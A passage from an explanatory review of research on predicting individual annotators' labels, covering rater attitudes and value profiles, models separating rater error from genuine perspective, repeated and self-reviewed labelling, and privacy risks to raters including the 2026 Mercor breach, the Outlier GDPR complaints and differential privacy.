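| Demographics | Age, gender, other "I am" statements | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | Opinions | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| Experiences | Hobbies, possessions, work | 66.7 | 56.1 |
| Relationships | Family and friends | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | Anything | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Five most similar comments | Anything | 71.4 | 62.6 |

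Demographics had the highest F1 of the four categories, and relationships had the highest accuracy. The demographic category was very broad, though, which makes it hard to compare with attitudes. It included almost anything that followed "I am", such as "I'm an omnivore", and the system selected such statements more often than statements of age or gender. The attitude category included remarks like "I think thats a good plan", which reveal nothing lasting about the person. Experiences were also at a disadvantage, since only 48% of commenters had five comments in that category, compared with 69% for demographics.

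Five random comments did almost as well as demographics and better than attitudes on F1, so the type of disclosure hardly mattered. Always predicting a verdict in the poster's favor would also have been more accurate than using any of the four categories.

Only the five most similar comments of any kind brought a clear gain, and three-quarters of those comments fitted none of the categories. Comments on this forum often open with a verdict on the post they answer, so the most similar ones may have shown the model how the commenter had judged similar conflicts. If so, much of the gain came from past labels.

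In two further tests, which reused posts from the training data, F1 was between 82.5 and 83.2 for every category, and none stood out.

### Attitude surveys and sexism labels

Surveys can measure attitudes more directly. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowd workers in the United Kingdom label posts as sexist or misogynistic, with up to 23 labels per post. The workers also completed three psychological scales. The first measures right-wing authoritarianism, which is linked to cultural conservatism and traditionalism. The second measures social dominance orientation, a favourable view of hierarchies between groups. The third measures hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminist changes disadvantage men unfairly.

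Compared with moderate scorers, raters high in authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds of calling a post sexist, and raters high in social dominance or neosexism had about a fifth of the odds. Men's odds were about three times women's. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the three attitude effects remained significant (p = 0.039 for each), but the gender effect did not (p = 0.073).

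Those p-values are too close to show that attitudes predict labels better than gender does. The estimates are also very rough because there were so few raters. The 95% interval for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to 90 times the odds. Raters with very high authoritarianism scores didn't differ significantly from moderate ones, so the effect doesn't rise steadily with the attitude. Agreement among the raters was barely above chance, so some of them may have been careless.

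Jiang and colleagues gave language models a short description of each rater's demographics and attitudes. This raised the macro F1 of a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 model from 63.8 to 65.8 but lowered Llama 3's from 50.3 to 43.4. Since each description combined demographics with attitudes, the results don't show which kind of information helped.

### Past labels, written values and demographics

Sorensen and colleagues compared these kinds of information on one scale. They introduced value profiles, written lists of the values a rater seems to hold. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote each profile from some of the rater's labels, with lines such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to predict the rater's other labels from the profile and the item.

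The table shows how much each kind of information lowered the test loss for new raters, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The past-label condition uses up to 16 labels per rater for DICES and up to 32 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Past labels | Value profile | Demographics | Profile and demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 0.158 | 0.117 | 0.128 | 0.158 |
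| Toxicity data used in jury learning | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 0.305 | 0.286 | not available | not available |

Past labels carried the most information on all four datasets, but removed only about 14% to 16% of the loss on the first three. On the toxicity data, a single past label provided 0.016 nats of information, five times as much as 18 survey answers about the rater. The survey included the questions about experiences of toxic comments that had helped in *When the Majority is Wrong*, where most test raters had probably also appeared in training. So asking about relevant experiences doesn't guarantee better predictions for new raters.

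Demographics worked well only on OpinionQA, where nearly all of the useful information came from politics and religion. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 nats, compared with 0.004 for race and 0.002 for sex. When Sorensen and colleagues split the survey answers into two sets, those about values provided 0.106 nats and those about identity provided 0.015. This is good evidence that values are more informative than identity, but OpinionQA asks about political and social issues, so knowing a person's ideology is close to knowing their answer. On the toxicity data, the answers about values provided only 0.005 nats.

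A value profile can't contain more information about a rater than the labels it summarises. It kept 71% to 76% of the usable information on the first three datasets, and unlike a rater embedding, people can read and correct it. The 94% it kept on ValuePrism is less impressive, because that dataset's "raters" are written values, rights and duties rather than people.

Much of the information in the profiles may also be about something simpler than values, namely how strict each rater is. On DICES, sorting raters into two groups, each with one shared profile, provided 0.064 nats of information, most of what individual profiles provided. The two profiles differ mainly in their tolerance of offensive language.

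### Traits that matter only for some texts

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for rater traits that matter only for certain texts, using four datasets on harmful language. For one text feature $x_i$ and one rater characteristic $d_j$, their statistical model has the form

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma d_j + \delta x_i d_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s rating of text $i$, $u_i$ and $v_j$ account for other stable differences between texts and between raters, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the residual. The coefficient $\gamma$ shifts a group's ratings equally on every text, while $\delta$ makes the shift depend on the text. If $x_i$ counts hateful words and $d_j$ is age, a positive $\delta$ means such words raise older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The full models included up to 5,264 effects, with a prior that pulled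 weak effects towards zero. Maurer and colleagues kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

On the offensiveness data that Orlikowski and colleagues used, no rater characteristic remained a predictor by itself, but hateful words affected older raters' scores more. On a hate-speech dataset, again no single characteristic remained, but age mattered in combination with ideology. Older conservatives gave lower ratings and older liberals gave higher ones. In D3CODE, a dataset with raters from many countries, women tended to rate comments with slurs about prostitution as more toxic.

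However, these patterns don't transfer reliably. When Maurer and colleagues split D3CODE's raters into two similar halves that had judged the same comments, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. One that did was the effect of a value, how much the rater cares about protecting vulnerable people from harm. The hate-speech data also produced an effect for Hindu raters on texts with many unusual tokens, but this seems to have arisen because they happened to receive more of those texts and tended to rate them as not hateful.

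The team analysed three subsets of the toxicity data separately, and only two rater variables remained predictive in all three: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both nearly restate the toxicity rating, so they predict it well without necessarily causing it.

### Why a good predictor may not be the reason

An attitude can predict a label because something else caused both. Suppose two commenters on the Reddit forum agree in a survey that adults should pay their own way. Both have sided with every poster who refused to lend money to a relative, and in every post so far the relative had a history of not repaying. Ana holds this view on principle. Ben once lent his brother money and never got it back, which shaped both his survey answer and his verdicts.

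Then a poster refuses to lend money to a sister who has always repaid on time. Ana still sides with the poster, but Ben thinks the refusal was unkind. Their past verdicts and survey answers are identical, so a model given only those must make the same prediction for both and get one wrong. A comment in which Ben mentions his brother's debt might help the model tell them apart, provided it had learned from other people how such an experience affects verdicts.

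Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the general problem in terms of causal inference. In their example, a medical expert asks a chatbot specialist questions and also prefers technical answers. The expert's background affects both which answers appear in the data and which are preferred, so a model can wrongly infer that people in general prefer technical answers. The same error can occur with Reddit verdicts because commenters choose which posts to answer. A second problem is that some features may always occur together, as refusals and bad debts do in Ana and Ben's posts. More data of the same kind can't separate their effects, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately changing one feature at a time.

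Asking raters for their reasons helps, but someone who has just called a comment toxic may rationalise by reporting whatever attitude fits that answer. Still, explanations show that raters who give the same label often have different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied a task in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found very different explanations for the same label in about 13% of the dataset. On the same kind of task, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that raters who reasoned alike were more likely to choose the same label than raters who chose the same label were to reason alike.

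### Changing the context

A model that has found a rater's reason should predict what happens when the relevant facts change. Let $y_j(x,k)$ be the label that rater $j$ would give item $x$ in context $k$, and let $\hat y_j(x,k)$ be the model's prediction. For a changed context $k'$ of a kind absent from training, the model should satisfy

$$\hat y_j(x,k') - \hat y_j(x,k) \approx y_j(x,k') - y_j(x,k)$$

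If siding with the poster counts as 1 and siding against counts as 0, changing the relative's history of repayment leaves Ana's verdict unchanged and lowers Ben's from 1 to 0. A model that predicts a change of −0.5 for both gets the average right but doesn't capture either person's reason. The test therefore needs the same raters to judge both versions, and must include raters who respond differently to the change.

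Sorensen and colleagues ran a related check by swapping value profiles. Given a question about refusing a vaccine, for instance, their model predicted opposite moral judgments for a profile that stressed the collective good and one that stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched each prediction to its profile 80% to 96% of the time, although the test used the pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most. This shows that the model responds sensibly to the words in a profile, but not that the profile describes the rater correctly. They acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings.

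Reclaimed slurs suit the stricter test because a researcher can change the supposed author without changing the text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about 100 texts for each of three slurs aimed at their own communities. The raters said whether they would report each text if the author belonged to the community and if the author didn't. Agreement was low in both cases, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 for authors inside the community and 0.15 for outsiders, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that lived experience partly explained the disagreement. Belonging to the targeted group therefore doesn't determine how a person reads the slur, and a model would have to predict which raters' answers depend on the author.

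Current moderation software may not get even the typical response right. Perspective API scores only the text, so it can't tell whether an outsider wrote it. Chance and colleagues found that, for two of the three slurs, its scores were closer to the judgments raters made when they assumed an outsider had written the text.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, gave language models context about a text's author. They made 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and filled them with different slurs. Six gender-queer raters judged whether the texts were harmful, first assuming the author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming the author was an outsider. The models tended to flag harmless uses even when told who the author was, and asking them to reason step by step helped little. No model's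 F1 was above 0.24 on texts that themselves suggested an author from the targeted group. F1 can be low partly because few such texts are harmful, but the false alarms are a real failure. The models had no information about individual raters, so their task was easier than predicting which rater would change their mind.

Even if a model passed such a test, some reasons would remain indistinguishable. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same people judge whether a statement followed from a caption and then from the photograph the caption described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, all from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. Raters kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but changed the reason in another 157. A model could predict all 157 of those unchanged labels correctly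 and miss the change in reasoning. Correct predictions are evidence for a reason only when the other plausible reasons would have led the rater to a different label.

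## Telling a rater's consistent error from a point of view

Suppose two raters mark every reclaimed slur as toxic. One doesn't know that members of the targeted groups use these words among themselves. The other knows this and objects to the words anyway. If both raters give the same comments the same labels, the training loss for their embeddings is also the same, and any difference between their vectors would come from random starting values.

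A developer would still want to correct the first rater's labels, which come from a misunderstanding, and keep the second's as a perspective, because they reflect a sincere judgment. Adding a line about in-group usage to the guidelines would probably change the first rater's labels but not the second's.

### One true label or one for each rater

An older way of using rater IDs assumes that every item has a single right answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each item $i$ one true label and each rater $j$ a table of error rates. The entry $\pi_j(l \mid k)$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. If $q_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, the probability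 of all the recorded labels is

$$\prod_i \sum_k q_k \prod_{j \in A_i} \pi_j(y_{ij} \mid k)$$

where $A_i$ is again the set of raters who labelled item $i$. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It works out how probable each true label is under the current tables, then uses those probabilities as weights to estimate new tables.

In a hypothetical example, five raters label 40 insults, 40 harmless remarks and 20 reclaimed slurs. They disagree only about the slurs, which four raters call toxic and the fifth, who knows the usage, calls harmless. The model fits the labels best by treating the slurs as toxic, because then only one rater has made mistakes. The model therefore estimates that the fifth rater misses 20 of 60 toxic comments. With that estimate, a "harmless" label from the fifth rater multiplies the odds that a comment is harmless by only 3,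 whereas the same label from a rater who errs one time in fifty multiplies them by 49.

If three of the five raters had known the usage, the model would have classified the slurs as harmless and estimated that the other two raters wrongly flag a third of harmless comments. Those two could be the pair from the opening example, and the model would give both the same error table.

Models with separate heads or rater embeddings have the opposite bias. They are trained to predict whatever a rater says, and their loss has no term for whether the rater is wrong, so they reproduce both the first rater's ignorance and the second's objection. In Xu and Jurgens's terms, the older models attribute disagreement to unreliable raters, while the newer ones treat it as systematic variation worth predicting.

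The labels can't settle which description is right. Let $p_j(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a perspective model gives to rater $j$'s label for comment $x$. Choose any rule $z(x)$ for the true label, and let the error rates depend on the comment as well as the truth. Then setting

$$\pi_j(y \mid z(x), x) = p_j(y \mid x)$$

gives exactly the same predictions, whatever rule was chosen. Dawid and Skene's own model is less flexible, since a rater's error rates are the same for all comments with the same true label. The data can contradict that. It implies that the fifth rater's 20 misses should be scattered among the 60 toxic comments, but all 20 fall on slurs. This shows that the disagreement has a pattern, though not who is mistaken.

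*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated how assuming a single true answer for each item affects a minority of raters. The simulation had 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and varied how often the two groups truly disagreed. Dawid and Skene's model, majority voting and three related methods stayed accurate for the majority but lost more of the minority's true labels as disagreement grew. Good raters could also be mistaken for careless ones. MACE, one of these methods, estimates how often each rater answers without trying, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.58 with the raters' real reliability.

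NUTMEG allows each group its own true label, which raised that correlation to 0.81. But it needs enough labels from each group. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 labels per item were too few when it made up 10%. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of politeness ratings but made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness ratings.

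The method still has the original problem within each group. It treats a member who sincerely disagrees with their group as unreliable, and a misunderstanding that the whole group shares as correct. This makes it a poor fit for reclaimed slurs, since Chance and colleagues found that even raters from the targeted communities agreed only slightly more than would be expected at random.

### Asking the same question twice

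Learning more about a rater's state of mind requires data beyond a single round of labels. A simple option is to ask the rater again later. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. On average, the workers repeated 74.2% of their answers, the finding that Xu and Jurgens cite, and the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5%.

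Comparing the average with agreement between different people gives a rough measure of how much disagreement lasts. Let $P_a(l)$ be the probability that rater $a$ gives label $l$ to an item. If each answer is a fresh draw from these probabilities, then for raters $a$ and $b$

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_l \big(P_a(l) - P_b(l)\big)^2$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often the two raters disagree with each other, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often each disagrees with their own earlier answers, averaged over the two. The difference is zero when both raters have the same tendencies, however erratic they are. The last two columns apply this to the results.

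| Task | Same rater agrees (%) | Two raters agree (%) | Difference (points) | Share of disagreement that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4 | 68.3 | 6.1 | 19% |
| Sentiment | 69.2 | 63.6 | 5.6 | 15% |
| Entailment (does one text follow from another?) | 72.6 | 58.6 | 14.0 | 34% |
| Anaphora (does a word refer to something?) | 80.5 | 76.2 | 4.3 | 18% |
| All four | 74.2 | 66.7 | 7.5 | 23% |

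On these difficult items, less than a quarter of the disagreement between people came from lasting differences. This estimate would be too high if workers remembered their first answers and too low if some had changed their minds. Lasting differences were largest for entailment, even though many researchers consider it more objective than judging offence. Raters' inconsistency also limits any model that predicts individuals. On the offensive-language items, even a perfect model of each rater's tendencies would correctly predict at most about 85% of single labels.

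When raters disagree with their own earlier labels, the change may reflect interpretation rather than error. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports on one expert reader who, three times over several months, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the plot. The boundaries stayed fairly stable (a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73), while agreement on the labels was much lower (0.17 to 0.29). In two of the myths, the reader often started the same role one step earlier or later than before. Shvets takes this as a sign that the reader was interpreting the text. A study of one reader, who had also devised the labels, can't establish that, but a plain consistency check would count every such change as noise.

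What repetition can't do is separate the two raters from the opening example, because both would give the same answers two weeks later. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a formula that makes the limit clear. With the letters adapted to the notation used here, rater $j$'s label for item $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_i + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_i,\ \rho_j,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

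The shared reading of item $i$ is $\mu_i$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s lasting departure from it. The item's difficulty is $\beta_i$, the rater's stable tendency to err is $\rho_j$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a momentary slip on occasion $t$. Asking the rater to label the same item again can reveal $\sigma_{ijt}$, which changes between occasions, but it can't separate $\delta_{ij}$ from $\rho_j$ because both stay the same.

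Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two kinds of agreement would separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected raters to disagree with each other on both, but expected each rater to be consistent only on the subjective items. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications didn't match the agreement patterns (p = 0.26), but the two researchers often disagreed with each other, so the mismatch may be due to the difficulty of applying the categories rather than a fault in the theory.

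### Removing careless raters

Many teams remove raters whose work looks careless. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, then excluded 19 of the raters. They also excluded 13 raters from a companion set of 990 conversations. Reasons for exclusion included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label.

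Neither criterion depends on agreeing with other people, so a slow, attentive rater passes whether they dissent or have misunderstood the task. The second criterion could occasionally exclude a sincere extremist, such as someone who thinks no chatbot reply can be unsafe. But experts considered over 40% of the conversations benign and about a fifth extremely harmful, so a rater who gives them all the same label is much more likely to be inattentive.

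Conditioning on identity makes this kind of filtering more important, because a rater who always gives the same label is the easiest to predict once the model has their ID. If such raters stay in the data, some of the apparent benefit of IDs may come from the model learning which raters weren't paying attention.

Filtering by agreement is riskier. In the example with 100 comments, the fifth rater agrees with the other four on 80. A careless rater who tosses a coin for 40 of the comments and answers the rest like everyone else would also agree on 80, on average. A rule that requires 85% agreement removes both of them and keeps the four raters who may have misunderstood the slurs. Before excluding anyone for low agreement, a developer could repeat the comments, which would show that the fifth rater answers consistently and the careless rater doesn't.

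### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

Raters can also explain their labels and later reconsider those explanations. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the *VariErr NLI* dataset this way. It covers natural language inference, in which a rater decides whether a statement is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral) given a short text. Four trained raters, one of them an author of the study, labelled 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. They could choose several labels per item and wrote one sentence explaining each label they chose, for a total of 1,933 explanations.

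At least a month later, each rater saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. That gave 7,732 judgments. A label counts as a legitimate reading if at least one person who chose it stood by their explanation, and as an error otherwise.

For example, one text says that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and raters had to judge the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and all four accepted their reasons. A third chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and all four later rejected that explanation. The fourth chose contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars, and later rejected this reason, though two other raters accepted it. Both entailment and contradiction count as errors under the definition,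 but the case against contradiction is clearly weaker.

Raters stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. If we count each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report errors on 188 of the 500 items, which must include items where one rater withdrew an explanation but another stood by the same label. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained.

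Unlike repetition, this procedure can help separate a rater's error from a point of view. If another rater explained that a slur was in-group usage, a rater who hadn't known this might withdraw the "toxic" label, while one who objected on principle would probably keep it. This only works if someone in the pool knows the usage and writes it down. If all four raters share a misunderstanding, they will approve each other's explanations and the error will pass as a valid reading. A rater might also withdraw a sound explanation because the others seem more persuasive, although hiding the names should reduce the pressure to conform.

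### Finding the errors automatically

Two rounds of expert work are expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A method's average precision is 100 if it ranks every error above every valid label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) later tested open language models, which wrote their own explanations for each label and then scored them. The table includes their best result.

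| How labels were ranked | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the raters' explanations | 17.6 | 21 |
| Datamaps (low probability throughout a small model's training) | 22.8 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B's scores for generated explanations (Zuo and colleagues) | 26.8 | 31 |
| GPT-4's scores for the raters' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
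| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four raters | 40.8 | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other raters | 46.5 | 47 |
| Fewest votes from the four raters, ties broken by Datamaps | 50.4 | not reported |

GPT-4's top 100 labels contained almost as many errors as the top 100 ranked by other raters' judgments, and much stronger models have appeared since. The false alarms matter more for telling errors from points of view. In the rankings by GPT models and by human judgments, at least 89 of the top 100 labels were either errors or valid labels on items with several valid readings. The ranking by approvals had 47 errors, so at least 42 of its top 100 were valid labels of this kind. Deleting all 100 would therefore remove nearly one valid label for every error. Labels with few supporters are more likely to be wrong, but some of them express minority views.

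Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors helps a model predict how 100 crowd workers would divide on new items. Removing the errors that raters had identified made predictions worse. BERT's F1 fell from 58.4 to 55.0, and its predicted proportions moved further from the crowd's. Removing labels that language models had flagged raised F1 in all 24 configurations but worsened the predicted proportions in 23. The worse predictions are only weak evidence that the raters were wrong to withdraw their labels. The crowd's answers also contain slips and misunderstandings, so a model trained on cleaner labels may match those answers less well.

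### Patterns of mutual approval

Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr judgments to find out whether the task has one truth or several. They estimated how much the chance of approving an explanation varied with the item, the judge, the explanation's writer, and the pairing of judge and writer. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for writers.

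They conclude that individual truths describe the data better than a single shared truth, mainly because raters differed in lasting ways and some pairs consistently understood each other. The evidence is weaker than that suggests. Judges may vary simply because some are stricter, which doesn't require them to see any item differently. There were only 16 pairings, and in four of them raters judged their own explanations, so part of the pairing effect may come from raters favouring their own work. Items also varied nearly as much as judges did.

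Chew and colleagues warn that two raters may agree for reasons other than a shared perspective. They might both rely on word overlap between the texts, or have learned from the same training examples. Specialists might form one cluster and novices another. With reclaimed slurs, raters who know the usage would approve each other's explanations, and raters who have never heard of it would also approve each other's.

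## Privacy costs of keeping rater identity and demographics

Asking raters to repeat or explain their labels can help distinguish mistakes from differences in viewpoint, but only if the developer knows which answers came from the same person. Majority voting doesn't require that link, so the developer can delete all information about the raters once each item has its merged label.

### What the developer has to keep

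To condition a model on rater identity, a developer must keep at least a code that links each rater's labels. Many systems also keep personal attributes. The survey behind the toxicity data, for instance, included questions about race, politics, sexual orientation and religion. Training then adds a vector or a written profile for each rater. A firm that pays raters also has to know who they are. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Outlier, a platform where people rate chatbot answers for pay, may collect details at registration that include name, country of residence, mobile phone number and email address.

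Labels linked to the same rater can identify that person even without a name or any attributes. In the toxicity data, five people rated each comment. Suppose a rater complains online about one of the comments. Anyone with the dataset can narrow 17,280 people down to five, and if the rater mentions a second comment, that will often leave only one, unless the same five people received the same batch. Anyone who identifies the rater this way can also see all of that person's other ratings.

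Labels also carry information about attributes. Mutual information is symmetric, so for a given item

$$I(D;Y|X) = I(Y;D|X)$$

A label therefore reveals as much about the rater's attributes as the attributes reveal about the label. Sorensen and colleagues estimate this information at 0.128 nats for an answer in the OpinionQA political survey and 0.003 nats for a toxicity rating. One toxicity rating reveals almost nothing about the rater, though small amounts can add up over many labels.

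A rater embedding condenses all of those labels into one vector, so it may reveal things the rater never disclosed. If some raters have stated their politics, anyone who holds the vectors can train a classifier on those raters and use it to predict the politics of the rest. Poddar and colleagues' vectors formed separate clusters for two kinds of simulated rater, but we can't infer from that how easily someone could predict a real person's race or politics from their vector.

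### Ordinary facts that single a person out

A quasi-identifier is a combination of ordinary attributes that is rare enough to single out one person. The table shows how quickly combining attributes singles out one person in an invented pool of 1,000 raters, assuming the attributes are independent. The last column shows which facts get special protection under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

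| Fact added | Share of the pool | Raters who fit all the facts so far, on average | Special category under Article 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50% | 500 | No |
| Aged 40 to 44 | 10% | 50 | No |
| Hispanic | 20% | 10 | Yes (ethnic origin) |
| College degree | 40% | 4 | No |
| Liberal | 25% | 1 | Yes (political opinions) |
| Bisexual | 10% | 0.1 | Yes (sexual orientation) |

With an average of 0.1, most combinations this specific fit nobody, and a rater who does fit one is the only such person about nine times in ten. Real profiles can be just as revealing. In the copy of the toxicity data used for *When the Majority is Wrong*, fewer than 9% of the full sets of answers belonged to more than one person. Somebody could identify a rater by finding the same facts next to a name, for example on a staff page or a social media profile.

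Free text can contain quasi-identifiers too. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago. The prompt includes no name, but a colleague could probably guess who wrote it. This matters for datasets such as PRISM, whose participants wrote their own prompts.

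Article 9 covers data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about a person's sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. This clearly includes the toxicity survey's data on race, politics and sexual orientation, and probably its question about how important religion is to the rater. It doesn't include age, gender, education or parental status, although these are still personal data. The attitude scales that Jiang and colleagues used are harder to classify, but a score for right-wing authoritarianism comes close to a political opinion.

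Organisations may not process special-category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with suitable safeguards. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show if raters who refuse lose the work. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. In that case, publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a rater embedding might count as special-category data if someone can infer the rater's politics from it, even if nobody asked about them.

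### The Mercor breach and the Outlier complaints

Two events in 2026 drew attention to how much the companies that employ raters know about them. The first was a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, that an intruder had accessed some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The intruder got in through malware hidden in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. The notice has no general list of the stolen data because Mercor told each recipient which of their own details the intruder had taken.

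In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it had no evidence of fraud. It did not say how many people that was, but even 1% would be almost 50,000.

Other accounts of what the intruder took are allegations. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of one lawsuit, the complaint describes about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs and US Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government identity documents. The complaint takes these figures from public reporting. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the hacking group Lapsus$ also claimed to have accessed Mercor's data, but Mercor didn't answer specific questions about that claim.

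Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that some of the plaintiffs suing over the breach also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' activity, shared their data with clients and trained AI systems on interview recordings without telling people clearly enough. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

The second event concerns Outlier, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), the complaints allege that Outlier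 tracked people with advertising and analytics tools while they worked and put them through repeated biometric identity checks run by a company called Persona. They also allege that Scale AI never answered workers who asked for copies of their own data.

Scale AI rejects the allegations as unfounded and inaccurate, saying that Outlier discloses its practices and requires contributors to consent to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) covered the dispute on 3 November. If regulators take up the biometric checks, they will probably have to decide whether consent is free when contributors must give it to keep working.

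Both cases are relevant because a rater ID stays anonymous only while the table linking it to a name stays private, and the company that pays the rater usually holds that table. Researchers who receive only the IDs can't protect raters from a breach at the company that recruited them. Neither case involved rater embeddings or any other method of conditioning on the rater.

### Limiting what a release reveals about one person

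Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person, whatever else an attacker knows. It works by adding randomness. User-level differential privacy applies the limit to everything one person contributed. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A training procedure $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

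$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, replacing everything a rater said can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

Many systems protect only one label at a time, which is much weaker for anyone who gives several. If 20 labels each have a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the guarantee for the person who gave them is

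$$20 \times 0.5 = 10$$

and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

Randomised response, a common way to protect labels, randomly flips some yes-or-no labels before anyone sees them. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it keeps each true label with probability $e^{0.5}/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 62%. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two kinds of rater someone is, and the two kinds would give opposite answers to every question. The attacker guesses correctly 62% of the time from one noisy label and 86% of the time from 20. In the worst case, which happens about once in 13,000 times, none of the 20 labels flips, and the labels are then 22,000 times as likely under the right answer as under the wrong one.

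Adding enough noise to each label to protect the whole person makes the labels nearly random. To guarantee $\varepsilon = 0.5$ across all 20 of a person's labels, each label can have only 0.025, and the system then keeps the true label 50.6% of the time.

### Private reward learning

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for a more efficient way to protect all of a rater's labels. They show that with randomised response, the bound on the error in a reward model's weights grows with the square root of the number of labels per person. Collecting four times as many labels from each rater would therefore double the bound, even though more data ought to help.

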